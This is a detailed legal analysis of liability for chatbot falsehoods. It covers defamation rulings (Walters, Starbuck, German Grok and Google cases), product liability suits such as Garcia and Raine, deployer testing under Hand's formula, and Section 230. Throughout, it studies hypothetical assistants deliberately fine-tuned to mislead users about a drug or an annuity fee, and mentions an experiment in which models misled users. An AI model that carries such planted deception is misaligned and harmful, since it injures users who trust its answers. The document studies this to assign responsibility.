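The first major US ruling on defamation by chatbot was *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. ChatGPT first replied that it could not open the link, according to the ABA Journal. After further questions, it falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from the foundation. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board, established within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it.

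The court ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three grounds:

- **Meaning.** Georgia law asks whether a reader could reasonably understand the statement as describing "actual facts", as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains. The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not. He knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, he had seen repeated warnings, and the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data.
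- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently. The court rejected his argument that releasing a model known to make errors is negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable however careful it was. He also failed to show actual malice, since OpenAI's expert testified without contradiction that the company had made great efforts to reduce errors.
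- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm, and he had not asked for a retraction, which Georgia law requires for punitive damages.

*Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, concludes that developers that give clear warnings and take strong measures against errors may be able to defeat such claims. A commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, approves of the result because it rewards companies for warning users and reducing mistakes, and encourages journalists to check what a chatbot tells them.

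In a brief quoted by Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*, Walters argued that OpenAI was like a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". The comparison has some force, since a caveat does not stop a rumour from doing damage. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, notes that if standard disclaimers are enough to defeat liability, there is little point in bringing any such case. He also thinks Walters's case was so weak that it offers limited guidance for stronger ones.

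### If the falsehood was designed

Much of the reasoning in *Walters* would not apply if a plaintiff proved that someone designed the falsehood. The ruling on fault depends on OpenAI's efforts to avoid errors. A company that trained its assistant to accuse a rival of fraud, knowing the accusation was false, would have acted with actual malice in its plainest form. Its efforts to make other answers accurate would not help it.

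The ruling on meaning is more likely to still apply, because it depends on what the reader would believe, and a reader does not know what the company intended. A company could therefore argue that its warning prevented anyone from taking the accusation as fact, even though it had planted the accusation itself. The best answer is that Riehl was an unusual reader with several reasons for doubt, which someone who has received a dozen correct answers from the savings assistant does not have. The ruling on damages would also still matter, since a person may receive little compensation for even a deliberate lie if nobody believed it.

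In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), a Delaware Superior Court judge considered an allegation that Google's AI was deliberately designed to be biased. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, lists 22 false statements that Google's AI products made between August and October 2025, including that he had sexually assaulted women, had a criminal record and took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Google does not claim that the statements are true. Starbuck alleges that the AI generated text admitting to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users.

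Google asked the court to dismiss the case, relying on *Walters*. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams refused. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence, whereas she did not yet know what disclaimers Google's users had seen. She also noted that Google cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of *intentional* falsehood.

The decision does not establish that Google did anything wrong. At this stage, a Delaware plaintiff need only describe a claim that could possibly succeed, and Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that AI output can be defamatory. Starbuck will eventually have to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence. The AI's admission is poor evidence of this, like Grok's account of its own instructions. Google argued that Starbuck is asking the court to believe a system that he says constantly makes false statements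 about him. The judge let him proceed, and said that the court could re-examine the admission once there was more evidence.

Starbuck must also show that the people at Google responsible for the statements had the guilty state of mind, which courts call bringing it "home" to them. The savings user faces the same problem of attribution in a fraud claim. Starbuck's strongest evidence may be two letters that reached Google's legal department on July 31 and August 12, 2025, before any of the statements he is suing over. If the letters identified those falsehoods and the people responsible ignored them, he could show knowledge without proving that anyone designed the bias.

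Starbuck had earlier sued Meta over a chatbot's false statement that he took part in the Capitol riot. He dropped that case after a settlement in which he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The case produced no ruling on liability.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google* includes evidence of lost business, which *Walters* lacked. The Minnesota solar contractor noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that former customers said they had backed out after reading in Google search results that the company had settled a lawsuit with the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. The government had never sued the company. Wolf River filed its case in March 2025, and no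 court appears to have decided by early December 2026 whether Google is liable. If the court treats Wolf River as a private business, the company will probably have to prove only negligence. The customers' reactions also weaken the argument that reasonable people do not take AI answers as fact.

### German rulings on Grok and Google

German courts have been more willing to hold companies responsible for what their AI writes. In August 2025, Grok's account on X replied to a user with a list of organisations that supposedly depended on government money. The list included the campaign group Campact, which denies receiving any. In September, LG Hamburg (2025), the regional court in Hamburg, ordered xAI to stop making the claim or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

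The court held that xAI had adopted Grok's statements as its own by presenting them on the account. It also rejected the idea that users discount a statement because an AI wrote it, reasoning that they would give particular weight to Grok's answers because Grok described them as based on facts. This reasoning is nearly the opposite of that in *Walters*, and it would apply easily to a savings assistant that its operator promotes as accurate. However, the order was short and interim, and xAI had offered no evidence that the claim was true.

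LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, issued a longer judgment on May 28, 2026, which the press reported in June. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, had linked a publishing house and its subsidiary to subscription scams. Google's autocomplete had suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a search for the publisher's name. One overview began with "Yes", but its top source, a law firm's article warning about other companies, did not mention the publishers.

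Google argued that it was just a search engine showing other people's information, so it had to act only when someone notified it of an obvious violation. The court disagreed, because the overview contained conclusions that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone. If Google were not responsible, the publishers would have had nobody to sue, since the owners of the linked pages had never made the accusation.

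Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that a speaker is still liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. It compared the overview to a newspaper headline, for which a publisher can be liable even if the article corrects it, and said the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link. The court also noted that the overview gave no indication that it might be unreliable, so a company might still argue that a prominent warning within the answer would have changed the outcome.

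By the time of the judgment, Google was showing different overviews for these searches. The court granted the injunction anyway, because Google had not given a binding undertaking and could not rule out that its algorithms would produce the false text again. A company that quietly retrained a deceptive chatbot after a complaint could still face an injunction for the same reasons.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the court's theory of liability as unusual. Google said it would appeal (Connor, DW), so a higher court may reject the theory. Both German orders were injunctions, which do not require the company to be at fault. A German claimant generally has to prove fault to obtain damages, so evidence that somebody designed the falsehood would matter much more in such a claim.

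## Product liability and negligence in the United States

Strict product liability, unlike most misrepresentation and defamation claims, does not depend on carelessness or dishonesty. A business that sells a defective product must pay for the injuries the defect causes, even if it took every reasonable precaution. Courts developed this rule for physical objects such as cars and water heaters, and they have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. A user who cannot rely on strict liability can still sue for negligence, but must prove that the company was careless.

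### Three kinds of defect

Most states recognise three kinds of product defect. The table applies them to the medicines assistant, assuming it counts as a product.

| Defect | Meaning | If the company ordered the false answer | If an outsider planted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | The product departs from its maker's own design | No | Arguably |
| Design | The design itself is unsafe | Yes | Probably |
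| Warning | The company did not warn of a risk it knew or should have known about | Yes, but this adds little | Only if the company should have found the error |

Courts use two main tests for a design defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, which plaintiffs usually show by pointing to a safer design the company could have used at reasonable cost. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California has let plaintiffs use either test. Florida's supreme court preferred consumer expectations in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and refused to make plaintiffs prove that a safer design existed.

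A medicines assistant trained to mislead about one drug should fail both tests. Users do not expect a drug-information service to be wrong about the same drug every time. The same assistant trained without the false examples would be a safer design and would cost no more to run. A user injured by a hallucination has a harder case. Nobody knows how to build a language model that never makes mistakes, so the user has to identify a practical precaution that would have prevented the hallucination.

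If a stranger or a rogue contractor planted the false answer, the user could also argue that the assistant has a manufacturing defect, because it departs from the accurate product the company meant to offer. That would help her, since a seller is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. The company would reply that every copy of the model has the same flaw, which usually indicates a design defect.

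A claim about warnings adds little in either case, because a company able to write an adequate warning about the drug could correct the answer instead. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's newer summary of product law, also says that a warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known US ruling on whether a chatbot can be a product is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, began using Character.AI in April 2023 and became deeply attached to chatbots that played fictional characters. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed nearly all of her claims to continue.

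The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service, but the judge held that it was a product insofar as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app". Garcia complained about the content of the chats, namely the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide, but she also alleged that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. The judge reasoned that even if the conversations caused the harm, they were possible only because of these design choices. She drew on *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Florida trial court treated Lyft's app as a product after a plaintiff claimed that it had distracted the driver who hit him.

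The negligence claim also survived. Florida law does not usually make one person responsible for another's suicide, and the judge rejected Garcia's argument that the company's control over its app created a special relationship with her son. The judge instead based a duty of care on Florida's broader rule that anyone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers when they released the app.

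Garcia's claim about missing warnings went ahead because she said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the risks. The judge noted, however, that a plaintiff who never read a product's warning cannot blame its wording for the injury. Someone who asked a chatbot about medicines without reading the notice above the chat window would have the same difficulty.

The judge also allowed a claim under Florida's deceptive-practices statute. Garcia had alleged that characters insisted they were real people, and that some carried labels such as "Psychologist". Her allegation that her son believed the characters were real was enough, even though she had not specifically alleged that he believed the therapist characters held licences. Because the claim resembled fraud, she had to identify particular statements and explain how they misled him. Someone suing over the savings assistant would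 have to do the same and would need a record of the conversation.

The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred the whole case. The judge accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech. But she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, because the defendants had compared it to video games and social media without explaining why "words strung together by an LLM" were speech. She cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*. Barrett suggested that the Constitution might protect an algorithm that carries out a person's choice to exclude a message, but not an AI tool that makes such choices itself.

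Under that distinction, selective deception may look more like speech than a chatbot's ordinary output does, because a company that trains its chatbot to convey a particular falsehood has made a human choice about the message. That result would be awkward, but the company would gain little from it because false commercial statements receive only weak protection.

Garcia made two kinds of claim against Google. The first was that Google had supplied a component of Character.AI, since the founders had developed similar technology as Google employees and their new company had built its product with Google's technology and computing services. The judge said that using technology Google had made publicly available would not be enough, but that Garcia had alleged much closer involvement. The second claim was that Google had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge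 and substantial help. Internal Google research had warned of the dangers of an earlier model, and Google had allegedly tailored its services to the company's needs. An ordinary cloud provider that rents computing power to the medicines assistant's deployer would be much harder to sue on this theory.

The judge dismissed outright only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. But she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and Rinkerman (2026) stresses in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* that her rulings do not establish that they were. In July 2025 she refused to let the defendants appeal immediately. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The law professor Eric Goldman suggested in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such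 early victories may give plaintiffs "false hope".

### Raine and the other ChatGPT cases

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco, California. Their amended complaint alleges defective design and failure to warn, each under both strict liability and negligence. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product, the strict-liability counts would probably fail, but the negligence counts could continue.

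OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, the company said that the chatbot had directed Raine more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had described risk factors dating from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Claims Journal, 2025). Causation would be simpler for the user of the medicines assistant, who asked one factual question and acted on the answer.

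In February 2026, the California Superior Court brought *Raine* and similar suits together in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). There were twelve suits at first (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026) and 33 by December (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. The families reply that putting emotional intimacy ahead of safety was a design choice and made the product defective. The litigation could last for years (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

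No court appears to have decided in 2026 whether a chatbot is a product. In April, a federal judge ruled only that a related case, *Lyons v. OpenAI*, should not be paused for the California proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI has also asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing partly that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*.

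In March 2026, a California jury found that Meta and YouTube had been negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, as SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts. The verdict is encouraging for plaintiffs, but it does not settle whether a chatbot is a product, because negligence can apply to services as well. Plaintiffs can also argue that a chatbot provides a service. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes a suit in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of practising law without a licence, after someone used ChatGPT to conduct litigation without a lawyer.

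A lawsuit may harm a company even if the court eventually rules that its chatbot is not a product. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that defendants can face extensive demands for records of design decisions and internal testing well before trial. If a company deliberately trained its chatbot to mislead, those records could damage it more than a ruling that the chatbot is a product.

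### Mushrooms, charts and chatbots

The main argument against strict liability is that information is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick wild mushrooms became critically ill after eating them and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability covers the physical book but not the ideas in it, and worried that liability without fault would discourage people from sharing what they know. It also held that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its accuracy.

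Other courts have reached similar results. In *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott* (1988), a nursing student injured herself by trying a remedy from a nursing textbook, and a federal court in Maryland refused to hold the publisher strictly liable. The facts closely resemble those of the medicines assistant. The court in *Garcia* also acknowledged decisions holding that the ideas in video games, films and Dungeons & Dragons books are not products.

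But the court in *Winter* recognised an exception. Several courts had treated aeronautical charts as products after faulty ones contributed to plane crashes. The court accepted those decisions because a chart is a highly technical tool, more like a compass than a book about how to use one. It added that software that fails to produce the result its makers designed it to produce might also be a product.

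The medicines assistant resembles a chart in that a user enters two drug names, receives a specific answer and acts on it without much interpretation. But it also answers in sentences, as a textbook does, and the error is in their content.

This is a bigger problem for the medicines user than it was for Garcia. The absence of an age check is easy to separate from what a character says, but when a company trains a model on false statements about a drug, the design choice and the content are almost the same thing. The user would describe the defect as corrupted training data, or as inadequate testing before the system went on sale. The company would say that training on false examples is just its way of writing a false sentence, and that an author's choice of words does not make a book a defective product. A court following *Garcia* could accept either description, so a careful lawyer would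 add claims for negligence and misrepresentation.

*Winter* is less of an obstacle to those claims. The plaintiffs there sued a publisher that had relied on someone else's work. A company that trains its own assistant to give a false answer is more like the author, and the decision does not protect an author who knowingly gives dangerous advice.

### Bodily injury and lost money

If the medicines assistant is a product, the rest of the claim fits product liability well, because the combination of drugs caused a physical injury, the kind of harm product liability is meant to compensate. Offering the assistant for free would not necessarily protect the company, because the Restatement (Third) extends strict liability to businesses that give products away to promote other commercial activity. The company would probably argue that the user was at fault for ignoring the drug's leaflet or not asking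 a pharmacist, which could reduce her compensation in many states.

The closest real case began in July 2026, when a Florida pastor sued OpenAI. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism (a blockage in the arteries of the lungs). His claim that the chatbot gave dangerous advice differs from a claim that OpenAI trained it to mislead users about one condition.

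Product liability does not fit the savings assistant, even if a court calls it a product, because the economic-loss rule generally excludes pure economic loss, which here includes damage to the defective product itself. The US Supreme Court adopted a version of the rule for maritime cases in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), in which defective ship turbines had damaged only themselves. The Court reasoned that product law protects people's safety, and that a buyer who gets less than she paid for should rely on contract law.

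The rule depends on how the loss came about, not its size. Suppose the medicines user has $30,000 in hospital bills and loses $10,000 in wages, a total equal to the $40,000 that the savings user lost on the annuity. She can claim the full amount because it resulted from a bodily injury, and she can also claim for pain and suffering, while the savings user can recover nothing under product liability.

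The savings user may do better if she does not call the assistant a product. In *Tiara Condominium v. Marsh & McLennan* (2013), Florida's supreme court limited the economic-loss rule to product-liability cases, so the rule would not block a Florida claim that the company carelessly gave her false information. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), California's supreme court let a helicopter maker sue for fraud over purely financial losses after a supplier falsely certified its parts. Fraud, negligent misrepresentation and state consumer statutes are therefore much more promising for her than a claim that the assistant was defective.

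### What a careful deployer would test

Suppose the deployer of the medicines assistant did not know about the false answer because it had tested only the assistant's general accuracy. To win a negligence claim, the injured user must show that the deployer owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her injury. Under the reasoning in *Garcia*, the duty should be easy to establish, because wrong answers about drug interactions can foreseeably hurt people and the deployer controls what it offers them.

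The harder question is whether reasonable care includes testing each drug separately. A well-known formula comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), in which Judge Learned Hand wrote that a failure to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely calculate these numbers, but the formula shows why a general test is inadequate here.

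Suppose the assistant covers 500 drugs and misstates the interactions of one. The deployer asks it 200 questions, each about a drug chosen at random. The chance that none of the questions is about the drug it misrepresents is (499/500)²⁰⁰, or about 67%. Even if one question is about that drug, and the assistant gets it wrong, the deployer sees a score of 99.5% and may dismiss the error as a hallucination.

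Asking five questions about each drug, or 2,500 in total, would be far more revealing. If errors are independent, an assistant that misled about 65% of the time, as GPT-4o did in the Stuttgart experiment, would answer all five questions about a drug correctly only about 0.5% of the time. At Gemini 1.5 Flash's rate of 45%, the figure would be about 5%.

If a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer, the test takes about 83 hours and, at $90 an hour, costs $7,500. Under Hand's formula, the company should pay for the test if it lowers the chance of a $500,000 injury by more than 1.5 percentage points. These figures are invented, but a jury could easily conclude that a company offering drug advice to the public should have paid for the test.

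The deployer's argument that other companies do not test by subject either would be relevant but not decisive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for not carrying working radios, although few other tugs carried them.

*Walters v. OpenAI* is a better precedent for the deployer, but unlike Walters, the user misled about medicines can point to a specific, affordable precaution. This would be harder for a user of a general-purpose chatbot, because nobody can test every subject it might discuss. A court would probably expect the company to concentrate on subjects where errors are dangerous.

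The savings assistant needs a much smaller test, which would take minutes. The company would need to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or its instructions.

The user must also show that a reasonable test would have caught the error. If the assistant gave misleading answers to most ordinary questions about the drug, a test of five questions would almost certainly have exposed the problem. If it gave the false answer only when a user mentioned a particular second medicine, the deployer could argue that even a careful test would have missed it.

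## Platform immunity and free-speech defences in the United States

Two federal defences could defeat many of the claims described so far, even if a chatbot's answer was false and harmful. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields online services from liability for information that someone else provided. The First Amendment limits liability for speech in both private lawsuits and government enforcement.

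Neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment is likely to protect a company that trained its own chatbot to mislead customers about a product. Section 230 matters more to hosts, and the First Amendment matters more when the falsehood is political or historical.

### The Section 230 test

Congress was reacting to *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), in which a New York court held an early online service responsible for a libellous message on one of its boards. The court reasoned that Prodigy had made itself a publisher by deleting some offensive messages. Prodigy received more than 60,000 messages a day and could not check them all, so it would have been safer if it had never moderated anything.

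The defence has three elements, which the litigator Graham Ryan (2024), in *Generative AI Will Break the Internet*, sets out:

- The defendant provides an "interactive computer service", which courts read broadly enough to include websites, search engines and social networks.
- The claim treats the defendant as the "publisher or speaker" of the harmful information, for example by faulting it for leaving a post online.
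- Another "information content provider" supplied that information.

An online chatbot probably meets the first element. Claims for misrepresentation and defamation usually meet the second, because they treat the company as the speaker, but a claim about a product's design may not. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed, because their claim concerned the feature, not anything a user had posted.

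The third element is the main difficulty for chatbots. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Several parties can be responsible for the same statement, so a company is not immune just because someone else helped create it.

### Material contribution

The leading case on shared responsibility is *Fair Housing Council of San Fernando Valley v. Roommates.com, LLC* (2008), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people renting out rooms with people looking for one. It made subscribers state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings they could see. Housing groups sued for discrimination.

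The court held that the site was not immune for its compulsory questions or for the search system built on the answers. But it was immune for an open-ended "Additional Comments" box, where some users wrote openly discriminatory preferences, because the site published those comments as written and had not asked for anything unlawful.

Under the court's test, a website loses immunity if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality". An editor would lose immunity, for example, by deleting the word "not" from a user's message that someone "did not steal the artwork". Merely improving the content, such as by correcting its spelling, does not remove immunity.

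Three of the eleven judges dissented in part, warning that online services would no longer know where immunity ended. The majority said courts should resolve close cases in favour of immunity. It also protected "neutral tools" that other people misuse, but did not define the phrase. Courts have disagreed about its meaning since.

### AI tools that write advertisements

The decisions closest to a ruling on chatbot output concern Meta's advertising tools. In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), the Australian billionaire Andrew Forrest sued over scam advertisements that used his name and likeness to promote cryptocurrency. He alleged that Meta's software mixed and matched the scammers' images and text, and used generative AI to produce versions that people were more likely to click. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case under Section 230 because the parties disputed whether the tools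 were neutral or had contributed to what made the advertisements illegal.

In *Court Revives Lawsuit Against Facebook Over Scammy Crypto Ads*, Goldman criticises the ruling because Forrest had not clearly explained how the tools worked. In August 2026, the judge found that Meta was grossly negligent in failing to preserve data about the tools. Where records are missing, the court will presume that Meta used every alteration its software created for an advertisement. A company that expects to rely on Section 230 therefore has good reason to keep records of what its AI changed.

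In *Bouck v. Meta* (2026), the plaintiffs had lost money on a Chinese penny stock after seeing advertisements in which well-known financial figures appeared to endorse investment groups. The scammers had allegedly used Advantage+ Creative, a Meta tool that writes new text and generates images. When a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advertisement about 10% weekly returns, it added a promise of steady weekly income from "our proven system".

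Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that Meta's AI ad tool would not have produced the language at issue without the scammers' inspiration, "but that language is still the creation of Meta" (extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy, *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads*, 2026). Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, says the decision can be read to mean that Section 230 does not cover anything new that a model writes, though it might still cover text the model copies word for word.

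Seeborg was also unpersuaded by Meta's argument that it did not know about the fraud because software had reviewed the advertisements. He said a jury could infer that Meta knew because the advertisements were so absurd. Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this penalises a company for having automated review instead of no review at all. A false but plausible annuity fee would be much less obvious, so it would be harder to infer that the savings assistant's deployer knew about it.

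On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, because Section 230 covered Meta's promotion of the scammers' advertisements. The plaintiffs had not claimed that Meta helped to write them.

The *Bouck* plaintiffs avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped create the false statements, but they still lost in June 2026. Their argument turned the case into a claim that false statements led people to buy securities, and a federal statute bars many group lawsuits of that kind under state law. The statute would not stop one saver from suing over the annuity on her own. It could block a class action if the annuity were variable, meaning that its value depends on investments, because courts have treated variable annuities as securities.

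### AI moderation and recommendations

Using AI to manage other people's content does not in itself remove immunity. In *Ryan v. X* (2024), an artist whose accounts X had suspended argued that the company lost its protection if an AI system made the decision. Goldman explains in *Suspended Twitter User Loses Lawsuit Due to Section 230* that the judge disagreed because the content on the accounts was still the artist's own. By the same reasoning, a model repository could use AI to screen uploads without becoming responsible for what its users upload.

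Courts disagree about whether Section 230 covers a platform's recommendations. *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (2024) concerned Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old girl who died after copying a "Blackout Challenge" video that TikTok's algorithm had recommended to her. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, held that the recommendation was TikTok's own expression, so Section 230 did not apply. It said the result might have been different if she had found the video by searching for it.

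Most other courts treat recommendations as part of a publisher's ordinary work of arranging other people's content. Quinn Emanuel cites two that have done so since *Anderson*, a federal appeals court in *M.P. v. Meta* (2025) and a New York appeals court in *Patterson v. Meta* (2025). The disagreement matters most to stores of user-made chatbots. A store that listed a deceptive chatbot only in search results would have a good claim to immunity almost anywhere, but if it promoted the chatbot on its front page, it could lose that claim in the Third Circuit.

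### Whether a model creates its answers

As of early December 2026, no US court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers a chatbot's own answers. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) called the application of Section 230 to newly generated output an issue of first impression. Companies have often not raised the defence. A researcher quoted in Nolan's *Section 230 protected social media companies from legal responsibility for misinformation* (2025) said Character Technologies did not use it in the *Garcia* case. Miller's *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026) reported that a suit by three Tennessee teenagers over sexual images allegedly made with Grok could test the defence.

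Most commentators think that a chatbot creates its answers. Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, said in 2023 that it would not be a defence when ChatGPT creates unlawful content. Senator Dick Durbin said at a hearing that Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed on a podcast that Section 230 does not apply to generative AI (transcript in Marcus, *Maybe Section 230 doesn't shield AI companies from liability, after all*).

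The statute's wording offers some support for giving chatbots immunity. Its definition of covered software includes tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", which could describe a chatbot that summarises web pages. But at the Supreme Court's 2023 hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google*, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-written poetry and polemics go beyond those activities.

The law professor Jess Miers argued for immunity in 2023 on the ground that a chatbot passes on what other people supply, since its knowledge comes from text that others wrote and it produces nothing until a user asks. Two older decisions support this argument. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's automated preview of a legal document placed a man's name next to words about a child sex offence in an unrelated case. In *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), Google turned scam locksmiths' false addresses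 into pins on a map. Federal appeals courts held Google immune in both cases, although its software had presented the information in a new form.

Opponents reply that this would make almost any writer a mere conduit. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also write by rearranging words they have encountered. It argues that the "remix" defence should fail if the falsehood did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Volokh warns that immunity could leave a libelled person with nobody to sue, since no human wrote the libel.

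Miers has reversed her 2023 position. She told Brown (2026), in *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online*, that chatbots express their developers' own framing, so developers are at least partly creators. She still thinks it would be hard to justify liability when a user deliberately gets around reasonable safeguards. Goldman has suggested that courts might treat the model and the user as co-creators.

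The users of the two hypothetical assistants did not do this. The savings user asked an ordinary question about a fee, and the false number came from neither her question nor the public web. Selective deception is therefore an easier case than a hallucination. Even a court that treated chatbots as conduits for their training data would have to ask who put the falsehood there.

### How the test applies to each party

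The table applies the Section 230 test to the savings assistant. These are inferences, because the decided cases concern other services.

| Party | Source of the false fee | Immunity |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuner that trained the model to give it | The fine-tuner | Very unlikely |
| Deployer that ordered it | The deployer and its contractor | Very unlikely |
| Deployer that unknowingly used a stranger's doctored model | The stranger, and arguably the deployer | Doubtful |
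| Base-model provider that only released the original model | Someone else | Likely, if it needs it |
| Repository that stores the doctored model | The person who uploaded it | Likely |
| Store that runs user-made chatbots | The user, and arguably the store | Uncertain |

The fine-tuner does much the same thing as the editor who deletes "not". Before the training, the model might have given the true fee or an answer such as "I don't know". Afterwards it gives a false fee, and because the false fee is what makes the answer unlawful, the fine-tuner has clearly made a material contribution to the unlawfulness.

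A company that deploys a chatbot cannot escape responsibility by hiring someone else to train it. In *FTC v. Accusearch* (2009), a website sold confidential telephone records that outside researchers had obtained. A federal appeals court held that the site was responsible for developing the information because it had paid the researchers to find it. The case also shows that companies can raise Section 230 as a defence against the FTC, but that the defence can fail.

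If a stranger had planted the false fee in a public model, the deployer could argue that another provider supplied it. The Ninth Circuit has protected people who pass on material that someone else offered for publication. But the deployer's system composed the sentence the user read, in the deployer's name. Under the reasoning in *Bouck*, that could make the sentence the deployer's own.

The deployer is also responsible for its own advertising, no matter who altered the model. In 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts unanimously held that Section 230 does not bar claims that Meta itself misled consumers about Instagram's safety (*With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn't Need to Repeal Section 230* (2026)). In July, a federal judge let four states present evidence that Meta made false statements about its content moderation (Daily Journal's *Judge rejects Meta's bid to shield moderation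 claims under Section 230* (2026)). A promise that the savings assistant is "accurate" should be open to the same kind of challenge.

Not every court agrees, at least when third parties cause the harm. In September 2026, a California federal judge held that Section 230 barred claims that Google had falsely advertised its app store as safe while the store carried cryptocurrency scams, according to Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now*. The plaintiffs can file an amended complaint.

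That ruling should encourage model repositories. A repository that stores a doctored model resembles an app store that carries a scam app, because someone else made the harmful item and the host did not alter it. A cloud service that rents out computing power is even less involved in producing the false answer. Either business may still have to show that a model's files count as "information" and that the claim treats the business as a publisher.

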